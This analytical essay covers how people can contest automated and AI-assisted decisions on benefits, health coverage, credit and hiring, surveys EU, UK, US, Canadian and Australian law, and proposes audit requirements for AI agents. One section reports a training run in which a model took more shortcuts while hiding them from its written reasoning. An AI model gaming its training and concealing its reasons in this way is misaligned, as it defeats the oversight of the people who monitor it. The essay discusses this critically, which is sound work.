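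Rechecking a random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of the error rate than counting successful appeals. The health department's Office of Inspector General had experts recheck 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, estimated that 13 per cent of refusals met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers that year reversed just over 80 per cent of appealed refusals, but patients appealed only 7.5 per cent. Using the share of appeals that succeeded as the error rate would therefore have overstated errors about sixfold, while counting only the reversed refusals would have understated them by about half. If the 13 per cent still held in 2024, about 530,000 refusals that year were wrong.

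Overturn rates also vary widely by type of care. For nursing facilities in June 2024, patients appealed 18 per cent of refusals and insurers reversed 95 per cent of those, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports a reversal rate of only 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals.

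The newest figures, for 2025, are in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers than those for 2024 and exclude urgent requests, so they don't show that refusals rose or that appeals became harder to win. Insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

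### AI in decisions about people since 2025

Some of those insurers use AI to review requests, as do the companies in Medicare's WISeR trial. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing-facility requests in OIG's review. It refused 14 per cent of them, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11 per cent. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's refusals on appeal. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let families pursue contract claims over naviHealth's software, which predicts how long patients will need care. The families allege that UnitedHealth relied on the software in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions, and OIG's figures don't show which refusals involved it. A patient can appeal to the insurer, and if the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically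 to an independent reviewer.

Britain's Home Office has tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Its own evaluation, published in 2025, found that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. The Home Office also removed 9 per cent of the summaries from the pilot because of inaccuracies or missing references to the transcript. Officials still make the decision, and a refused applicant can usually appeal to an independent tribunal. But the applicant can't point out what a summary omitted unless she knows it exists and can read it.

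Job applicants have the weakest means of contesting a decision of the three groups. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's systems and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate, which the company denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. American employers generally don't have to give rejected applicants reasons or a hearing, so a lawsuit may be the only way to find out which factors the software used.

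### The case for letting machines decide

Human decisions are not a reliable standard either. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reports that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large. OIG examined Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to pay for care and found that 18 per cent were wrong, mostly because of human error in manual reviews and faults in the insurers' systems. In Michigan, the 2017 review reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator.

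Speed also matters to someone waiting for money or treatment. Medicare Advantage insurers took a median of about a day to answer standard requests in 2025, when the legal limit was 14 days, and KFF attributes this at least partly to technology. Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its 14-year-old benefits system on 9 November 2026. It plans to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims, according to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026). That seems sensible, provided that the software can identify complicated claims.

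Consistency is a weak argument for automating these decisions, because a consistent program with a bad rule harms everyone the rule affects, while an erratic official harms some of the people she sees. MiDAS applied the same decision trees to everyone and so produced tens of thousands of wrong findings in less than two years. But an agency can test a program on thousands of old files before using it. It can also run a language model ten times on the same claim and send the file to a person if the answers differ, which it could hardly do with ten officials.

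In a fair comparison, officials and the AI would decide the same randomly chosen files, and experts would judge both sets of decisions without knowing which was which. Michigan's figures don't provide one because the agency did not assign cases at random. The computer's findings fared worse than those that had gone to investigators, but the investigators may have received clearer cases of fraud.

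AI could improve appeals as well. A language model can draft a submission in seconds for someone who could not write one, though it may cite cases that do not exist. A simpler use of automation would be to forward cases to an outside reviewer without waiting for the person to ask. Medicare Advantage already does this when an insurer upholds its own refusal, while Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, has no automatic outside medical review. Medicaid insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed refusals in 2025, against 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage. OIG has suggested that the prospect of an outside review makes insurers examine their own refusals more carefully. The gap is only weak evidence for this, because the two programmes cover different patients and treatments, but automatic review would cost little to test.

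## What the law requires of automated decisions about people

Laws written for automated decisions rarely require anything like Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review. Most give a person some information and, at best, a review by someone who works for the organisation that refused her. Several are about to change. An Australian disclosure duty begins on 10 December 2026, and new rules in California and Colorado start to apply on 1 January 2027.

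### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. Its Article 22 has four paragraphs.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on them. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing a loan or a job application will usually be serious enough to qualify. The EU's Court of Justice reads this provision as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

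The second paragraph lifts the ban in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

Under the third paragraph, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. This doesn't cover decisions that a law authorises, which include most of those made by public bodies. The authorising law must supply its own "suitable measures" for these. If software stops a claimant's benefit, she therefore has to read her country's benefits law to find out how to challenge the decision.

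The fourth paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. An automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in either case. An automated disability assessment would have to meet these conditions.

Other articles of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about such decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and answer requests within a month, or three months for difficult ones. A person can also complain to a data protection authority, sue, and claim damages.

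In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that would make the contract exception easier to use. The digital-rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that Parliament still had to agree on its own position. The 2018 wording stands until Parliament and the member states reach a deal.

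### A credit score can be the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would owe the loan applicant an explanation, since SCHUFA, which produced the score, had not made the lending decision, and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

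The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies. It doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the article to apply. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, but loan officers who check every file carefully will also agree with an accurate score most of the time. A regulator could distinguish careful review from routine deference by examining files in which the score was wrong and counting how often the officers noticed.

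### What the company has to explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which produced the assessment, cited trade secrets and wouldn't explain it fully. The Court of Justice ruled on her case, C-203/22, in February 2025.

It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

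That last suggestion is a counterfactual, which may not expose a mistake on its own. But she also has a right to see the data held about her and to have errors corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal. A person challenging a score would benefit from asking for both the explanation and the data.

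The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This seems a fair compromise, though it works only if the authority has someone who can understand the material.

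### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (European Commission). The right applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, education, public benefits, credit and asylum.

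Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, as Article 22 of the GDPR is. If a caseworker reads an AI's recommendation and then makes up her own mind, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but Article 86 still covers it. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR's. Article 86 does apply only where no other EU law already provides the same right. But the GDPR often provides no equivalent for decisions that a person makes with an AI's help, so Article 86 seems to add more than the essay suggests. Its larger weakness is that it gives people a right to an explanation but no right to a review or a changed decision, and it sets no deadline.

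Article 86 also has no practical effect for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not change Article 86, but it postponed the rules that define these systems as high-risk from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), Article 86 may formally apply during the delay, but no system yet counts as high-risk.

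The Act will apply to a system already on the market by December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of that model went on sale. On that wording, an insurer could install a model in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027 and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An AI agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months will probably lose the exemption sooner, although the regulation doesn't say whether such a replacement counts as a significant change.

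### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

Under the old rule, a company needed a contract, a law or explicit consent before it could let a machine decide alone. Now it can rely on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. An employer can therefore let software reject applicants without asking for their consent. The stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data.

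The Act kept the safeguards that apply after a decision. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she wants it, and let her contest the result. Britain has in effect moved the protection from before the decision to after it. That is reasonable when someone can quickly reverse the decision, but it works poorly when a job has gone to another applicant before anyone reviews the file.

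The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". This is clearer than the EU's wording, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could narrow the right without a new Act of Parliament.

### The United States

The Constitution sets a minimum of due process for government decisions. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* cites the Supreme Court's requirement that notice be "reasonably calculated" to tell people about a case and let them object, and argues that this matters especially when an AI system is hard to understand. Many federal programmes also have their own notice and hearing rules. How much more the Constitution requires depends on the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

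Federal agencies also have to follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who oversee them, or stop using them. They must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Senior AI officials at each agency can waive these requirements, and individuals generally can't sue to enforce a memorandum. M-25-21's 2024 predecessor also required notice, as Abiri records, but the new memorandum dropped the duty to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision.

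No federal law generally governs automated decisions by private companies. The main exception is credit, where the rules are decades older than current AI systems. A lender must respond to a completed application within 30 days and, if asked, give specific reasons for a refusal. A credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry. These rules apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

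Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays the law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It drops the old law's duty of care and annual impact assessments, and only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It still requires notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). The news aggregator Particle.news also lists individual explanations, a right to correct data and a duty to keep records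 for three years. The attorney general has to finish writing the detailed rules before the law takes effect (Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026).

California's privacy regulator has written its own rules, which bind larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. Before using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, these businesses must notify people. They must also explain the technology's logic and the result on request, and usually let people opt out. The business, not the consumer, can choose to replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has the power to overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

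California's rules are unusually precise about human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the rules treat the decision as automated.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, binds federal departments. It covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace it. Before launch, a department must complete a questionnaire that rates the system's likely impact from level I to level IV, and publish the result. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Departments must give people notice beforehand and an explanation afterwards, and must tell them how to challenge the decision. The directive doesn't create a new appeal, so people have only whatever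 appeal already exists. Older systems had until June 2026 to meet the directive's latest version.

The directive does not cover private companies. Since September 2023, however, a Quebec law has required businesses to disclose fully automated decisions, give reasons on request, and let people present their case to an employee who can review the decision.

Australia's Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the government consulted on one from November 2024. That framework has no firm start date, but a much smaller reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must then state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty also covers programs that substantially help a person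 decide. A Robodebt recipient would have learned from such a policy that the department used software, but not that it had averaged her income.

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter wasn't a legal decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. When a computer acts alone, the same reasoning could leave a person unsure whether there is a decision to appeal, unless the statute treats the computer's output as an official's decision.

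### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is covered | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Right to contest | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing significant, solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, or as national law provides | Yes, or as national law provides | One month, up to three | Regulator, court, damages |
| AI Act, Article 86 (no practical effect before December 2027) | People affected by decisions based on high-risk AI | Under a separate article | On request | No | No | None | Complaint to regulator |
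| UK, Articles 22A–22D | People facing significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One month, up to three | Regulator, court, damages |
| US Constitution | People from whom government takes liberty or property | Yes | Usually | Impartial decider | Yes | Depends on the case | Court |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | People affected by federal high-impact AI | No general duty | No general duty | When appropriate | When appropriate | "Timely" | Agency's own process |
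| Colorado (from January 2027) | People facing decisions that a tool materially influences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correction and review | Rules pending | Attorney general |
| California (from January 2027) | Consumers, workers and applicants dealing with covered businesses | Before use | On request | If offered instead of an opt-out | If offered instead of an opt-out | 45 days for an explanation, up to 90 | State enforcement |
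| Canada's directive | People dealing with federal departments | Yes | Yes | At levels III and IV | Existing appeals | None of its own | Existing appeals, court |
| Australia's Privacy Act (from 10 December 2026) | People dealing with covered organisations | In the privacy policy | No | No | No | None | Regulator |

### The manager who approves the list

Suppose software ranks 400 job applicants, and a manager takes one minute to approve its list of 380 rejections, or about a sixth of a second for each. European data protection authorities have long said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, so Article 22 should still apply, as should the British and Californian rules. But a rejected applicant doesn't know how long the manager took. To find out, the applicant would have to persuade a regulator to ask, and the company may not have recorded the time.

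Suppose the manager spends two minutes on each applicant, almost 13 hours in all. The decisions are then probably no longer "solely" automated, so the applicants would lose every protection in Article 22, even if the ranking influenced every decision. Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed about 9,900 fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. A right limited to solely automated decisions might have excluded everyone in those cases.

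Colorado avoids this sharp cutoff by testing whether a tool materially influenced the decision. Businesses can fairly object that a spreadsheet might also influence a decision, and that explaining every such case would be expensive. The duties could increase with the software's role, requiring an explanation whenever it materially influenced the result and a full new review whenever nobody can show that a person examined the case.

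### Private companies

A person's rights also depend on whether a government or a business made the decision. The US Constitution, M-25-21 and Canada's directive bind governments, while California's rules bind businesses. The European and British laws cover both, which makes more sense to the person affected, since losing an income does the same harm whether an agency or a company stopped it.

American job applicants have weak protection even where new rules apply. California lets an employer refuse to let applicants opt out if it uses the software only to assess whether they can do the job, and if the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant like Derek Mobley could get a notice and an explanation there, but the rules would not guarantee him an appeal. He would also find it hard to show that the software discriminates, because only the employer and the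 vendor know how it has treated other applicants.

### A right without a procedure

A London driver who wants to appeal a penalty knows where to send the form, who will decide and how long she has. A mortgage applicant in Paris who is refused by an automated system has a right under the GDPR to "contest the decision", but the regulation doesn't specify what evidence is enough, who should review the decision or whether the refusal stands in the meantime. She can also ask for a person to intervene, but that person can be an employee of the bank. The law on automated decisions therefore gives the applicant notice and a chance to answer, but she has to go to a regulator or a court for an impartial decision-maker.

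That can take years. The Austrian customer's case, over a contract worth €10 a month, reached the Court of Justice in 2022, and the court ruled in 2025. The ruling helped everyone in the EU who wants an explanation, but few people with a wrong credit score could wait that long for one.

A bank or agency could offer much more without waiting for the law to change. It could name a reviewer outside the team that made the decision, set a deadline and say what happens if the review is late. Legislators could require the same, borrowing from the parking tribunals, and add automatic outside review for decisions about income or medical care.

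## Requirements for an AI agent that decides about people

An agency or company that lets an AI agent decide cases can follow a stricter procedure than the law requires. The failures of traffic cameras and benefit systems suggest ten requirements.

Suppose a state agency pays 100,000 people a benefit of $800 a month, and an AI agent rechecks every claim each month. The agent reads payslips and medical letters, looks up wages in an employer database and compares the results with the agency's written policy. In 4,000 cases it finds that the person no longer qualifies, and the payments stop unless someone intervenes.

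| Requirement | Reason | Test for an auditor | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid, published rule | An unlawful rule harms everyone it reaches | Trace 50 findings to a clause, its legal source and its start date | A finding relies on guidance that claimants can't read |
| Sampled error rates | Appeals miss people who give up | Have independent experts decide random cases again | The agency quotes its overturn rate as its error rate |
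| A complete decision record | Nobody can check a decision that nobody can reconstruct | Ask an outsider to rebuild 50 old decisions from the record alone | Staff rerun the agent to find out why it refused someone |
| A notice with the evidence | The claimant may know facts that the agency doesn't | Put errors in sample notices and see whether lay readers find them | Callers ask what they did wrong |
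| A pause before serious harm | Back pay doesn't undo an eviction | Compare the date each payment stopped with the deadline for a challenge | Payments stop while a challenge is open |
| Proof rests on the agency | The agency holds the records | Check whether the file supports findings against people who never replied | Adverse findings rise when fewer people reply |
| A free review by a person who can reverse the finding | The claimant needs someone with both independence and authority | Submit challenges to findings known to be wrong and count the reversals | Reviewers uphold almost everything within minutes |
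| Vendor pay unrelated to adverse findings | A bonus for refusals rewards doubtful ones | Recalculate last year's invoices with half as many refusals, which should leave the total unchanged | An invoice has a line for savings |
| System-wide correction | One person's appeal can expose an error in thousands of cases | Give the agency a proven fault and time how long it takes to list every affected case | The same mistake returns in later appeals |
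| Published statistics | Outsiders can't notice a problem in figures they never see | Recount one month's challenges from the original messages | Totals appear late or combine very different kinds of case |

Most of these tests require the decision record, so an agency that can't produce one should not deploy the agent. The agency should also write down the pass marks before launch, because a 10 per cent error rate may seem acceptable once the agent is saving money.

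Some decisions should not be left to an agent even if it could pass every test. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) studied language models in child welfare, where caseworkers discuss ambiguous cases with colleagues and supervisors and revise their views as they go. The models could not replicate this process, although the practitioners who co-wrote the paper valued them for picking out important signals in long case files. An agent could reasonably prepare such a file, but people should make the decision.

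### What counts as a wrong finding

Suppose independent experts re-decide 400 randomly chosen adverse findings every three months. At 45 minutes each, this takes 100 hours a month, or two-thirds of one person's time. If they judge 40 of them wrong, the error rate is 10 per cent, give or take about three points, and the agent is wrongly stopping the benefits of around 400 people a month. The experts should also check a sample of approvals, because otherwise the agency could lower this error rate by approving everyone.

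The experts first have to agree on what counts as a wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between misjudging what a person's characteristics support and misjudging the person herself. A claimant may be unable to work because of an unusual illness, yet have medical records that look just like those of people who can. Refusing her claim would be reasonable given her file, but still wrong. Experts who read only the file will miss such cases, so they should telephone perhaps 50 of the 400 claimants and ask what the file leaves out.

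The answer key used to test an agent can also be faulty. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited tests that score language models on applying written policies. In one test, two records contained the same policy, the same facts about the applicant and the same question about a benefit for Native American students of health care. The "correct" response in one was to ask whether she was Native American. In the other it was "No", because the test's designers had evidence about her status that they did not show to the model. A model that gave the same response to both would fail at least one.

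An agency should be wary of buying an agent based on its benchmark score. The experts who check the agent's findings need the same file it had, and they must be allowed to answer "ask the claimant". The agent needs that option too, because if it can only approve or refuse, it will sometimes treat a missing payslip as proof of hidden income.

### One policy, several readings

Conventional software applies a rule in the same way until someone changes the code. An AI agent may instead receive a written rule such as "the claimant must live alone for most of the month" and have to decide whether a son who comes home from university at weekends counts as living with the claimant. It can interpret the same rule differently on different days.

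Suppose 1,000 claims a month depend on that sentence, and the agent refuses each of them in one run out of five. About 200 people a month then lose their benefit, though their claims are as good as those of the 800 who keep it.

A model's "temperature" controls how much randomness it uses in choosing words. Setting it to zero makes answers more consistent but doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests and repeated them with different random settings. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, flipped between refusing and complying at a rate of 23.6 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 5.1 per cent at zero. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), which used 500 questions, suggests that answers may vary because a cloud service sends identical questions to machines that round numbers slightly differently,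 or carries out the same calculations in a different order.

Judgements about need can vary even more. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), two small models ranked people by vulnerability, and the correlation between rankings from different runs ranged from near zero to moderate. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well be more consistent. An agency can check this by rerunning old files.

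The agency can also rerun every adverse finding four more times before sending it out. If the agent refuses a claim in one run out of five, the chance that all four extra runs refuse it too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The reruns would catch almost all of the 200 unlucky claimants, and one reviewer could examine their files in a month. But reruns would not reveal a sentence that the agent misreads every time. It would be better for an authorised official to decide what "live alone" means, publish the answer and add it to the policy.

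Agents often look up similar past cases when a rule is unclear. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested how this affects their decisions. Three people judged 40 of its test cases from the written policy alone, and the policy did not directly settle 35 of them. The recorded outcomes of past cases shifted the models' decisions, and with one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they did so under every public policy in the experiment.

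Following precedent is often sensible, and courts do it for consistency, but a wrongful refusal in the archive can lead to more wrongful refusals. If 280 wrong findings a month go uncorrected, the archive gains 3,360 bad precedents in a year. Correcting a fault throughout the system therefore requires correcting the archive too, and the notice should identify any past case the agent used.

### Keeping enough to check the decision later

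In Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), *Contestable AI by Design*, a review of earlier research, the recommended record includes the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model at the time. An agent's record needs more, because the agent chooses some of its own evidence:

- the exact policy, instructions and model version, with the settings;
- every search that the agent ran, the documents it opened and the results it passed over;
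- every action it took with another system, and what came back;
- the output of every run, including any that the agency discarded;
- what each human reviewer saw and did, with times.

It is easy to forget to save the replies the agent receives from other systems. If the employer database showed wages of $900 in May and the employer corrected them to zero in June, an appeal officer who looks in August will see nothing to explain the refusal. Storage is no more of an obstacle than it is for cameras. At an assumed five megabytes per claim, a month's records would fit on one ordinary drive. Privacy is a more serious objection, because the records contain medical letters. The agency should restrict access to the records and delete them once the time for appeals and corrections has passed.

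Models also change between a decision and its appeal. If the vendor installs a new model in July, rerunning a May claim in August tests the wrong model. The agency could require the vendor to keep each old model available until the last appeal ends. It would be safer to issue only findings that a person can check without any model, by comparing the cited documents with the cited clause.

A new version of the agent needs to be compared side by side with the old one, just as updated camera software does. If the two versions disagree on 1,000 of a month's 100,000 claims, that is only 1 per cent of claims, but it equals a quarter of the month's 4,000 adverse findings. Experts should then examine a sample of the disagreements, and someone should be able to explain why the agent now treats those people differently.

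### Why the agent's own reasoning is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out what influenced the result, so pasting it into the notice would be convenient but might not fully explain the decision.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run from Google's development of its Gemini 4 models. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the language of shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to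 36.4 per cent by the end.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and no production model came from it, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often a benefits agent would hide its reasons. But they do show that training can make reasoning look cleaner without improving behaviour. Even before the penalty took effect, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

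A benefits agency could easily repeat the mistake if its vendor trains the agent to avoid explanations that mention a claimant's nationality. The agent might stop using nationality in its decisions, or it might keep using it without mentioning it.

The notice should therefore give reasons that someone can verify, by citing the clause, the facts that meet it and the document that proves each fact. An auditor can test whether those facts mattered by changing them. If the agent refuses a claim because of a payslip, the result should change when the auditor removes the payslip but not when the auditor changes only the claimant's name. The auditor also has to rerun some unchanged files, because a result that changes with the name might also have changed on a rerun with the same name.

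Officials can also give reasons that differ from their real motives, so courts compare those reasons with the case file. The decision record should include an agent's written reasoning because it may help an investigator find a fault, but the agency should never offer that reasoning as proof that the finding was right.

Huang and Grote leave it to the affected person to detect an error in her own case. A claimant should only have to identify the fact or the interpretation of the rule that she disputes, as with a disputed camera reading. The agency should then have to prove its finding from the file.

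### A second model as reviewer

An agency may want a second model to check the first one's findings, because a model costs little and isn't subject to fatigue. The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes, as it does with two human reviewers.

If the second model catches 80 per cent of the 400 wrong findings, 80 remain. But if half of the 400 come from a misreading that both models share, the second model catches none of those and 80 per cent of the others, which leaves 240. Two models could easily share errors if they were trained on similar text, apply the same ambiguous policy or use the same archive of past cases.

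The experts identified 40 wrong findings in the quarterly sample, so the agency can test the second model directly by counting how many of those it also objects to. The second model should decide from the file before it sees the first model's conclusion, for the same reason that a human reviewer should.

Alfrink and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, in which the second system belongs to an outside body and any disagreement can go to a person. An outside body could choose its own model and write its own instructions, so it would probably share fewer of the agency's mistakes. It would also hold a separate record of every decision.

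A model should not decide the final appeal. The main reason is that a claimant who says the agent misread the policy needs a reviewer who can overrule the agency's reading, and an agency is unlikely to give a model that power. The same review argues instead that a machine can't hold a real exchange of arguments with the person affected, because it can explain only how it reached a result, not why the result is right. That argument looks weaker now that models can discuss a case at length.

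### When AI writes the appeals

If claimants contest 15 per cent of the 4,000 adverse findings, the agency receives 600 challenges a month. At 45 minutes each, these take 450 hours, so the agency needs three reviewers who each work 150 hours a month. If claimants then start asking chatbots to write their appeals and the contest rate rises to 60 per cent, the agency receives 2,400 challenges a month, which take 1,800 hours, and it needs twelve reviewers.

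If it keeps only three reviewers, the backlog grows by 1,800 cases a month. After six months, 10,800 people are waiting, and the three reviewers would need another year and a half to clear the backlog even if no new challenges arrived. In *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), an Amsterdam civil servant reported a similar backlog in freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind. Amsterdam drivers could already use a free service that objects to parking fines for them.

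It would be easy to dismiss the new appeals as spam. Whether they are depends on who sends them. Suppose that 30 per cent of the wrongly refused claimants used to complain and that, with a chatbot's help, 80 per cent now do. Assume also that reviewers decide every case correctly:

| | 15% contest rate | 60% contest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges a month | 600 | 2,400 |
| Challenges from wrongly refused people | 120 | 320 |
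| Overturn rate | 20% | 13% |
| Wrong findings left in place | 280 | 80 |
| Reviewers | 3 | 12 |

The agency now corrects 200 more wrong findings each month, although the overturn rate falls. An official might misread the lower rate as proof that people are abusing the process. At a wage of $40 an hour, the nine extra reviewers cost $54,000 a month, or $270 for each additional person who gets her benefit back, which is about a third of one month's payment.

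The agency should therefore hire the reviewers, at least at first. It can probably afford them, because if officials used to spend ten minutes on each of the 100,000 claims, the agent has replaced the work of about 111 people. The agency should budget for twelve reviewers before launch, since the Amsterdam civil servants pointed out that a city has to predict the number of requests to have enough staff.

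The agency can then reduce the work without turning anyone away. The easiest step is to ask for a missing document before the agent refuses the claim. An appeal form can also list the facts in the notice and let the claimant mark the wrong one and attach proof. If half of the 2,400 challenges dispute a single fact and take 15 minutes each, the total falls to 1,200 hours, or eight reviewers.

Software can then group challenges that seem to have the same cause. One Amsterdam civil servant said that when ten citizens make the same complaint, the city should consider that "there might be something wrong". If 300 challenges concern one employer's late wage reports, a reviewer can settle the common question once and apply the answer to everyone affected, including people who did not complain.

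A model could also grant the clearest challenges by itself, for example when a new payslip shows that the wages belonged to someone else. It should not reject any, because a wrong rejection may leave a person without an income. Wrongly granting a challenge costs the agency some money, and the agency can measure that loss by auditing a sample.

Charging a fee or rejecting text that looks machine-written would reduce the number of appeals faster, but both would exclude people who should be heard. A chatbot helps many people like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, who needed an oral hearing, make their case in writing. It may invent legal cases, but a reviewer can ignore those and check whether evidence such as a payslip is real.

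### What a pause costs

Delaying the effect of a finding is the most expensive requirement. If the agency keeps paying all 4,000 people for a month while they decide whether to challenge the finding, it pays $2.88 million to the 3,600 who don't qualify. That comes to $7,200 for each of the 400 people it protects from wrongly losing their payments. The agency may be able to recover some of the money, but demanding it back quickly from people with little income would cause new hardship.

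With sampled error rates, the agency can target the pause at the findings that are most often wrong. Suppose half of the findings rest on confirmed facts, such as a new job that the claimant reported herself, and only 1 per cent of those are wrong. The other half rest on judgement or missing papers, and 19 per cent of those are wrong. A month's pause costs about $79,200 per protected person in the first group and about $3,400 in the second. Spending $3,400 seems worthwhile to protect someone whose benefit pays the rent. The agency could let well-confirmed findings take effect at once, with an emergency payment for anyone who can show a likely mistake.

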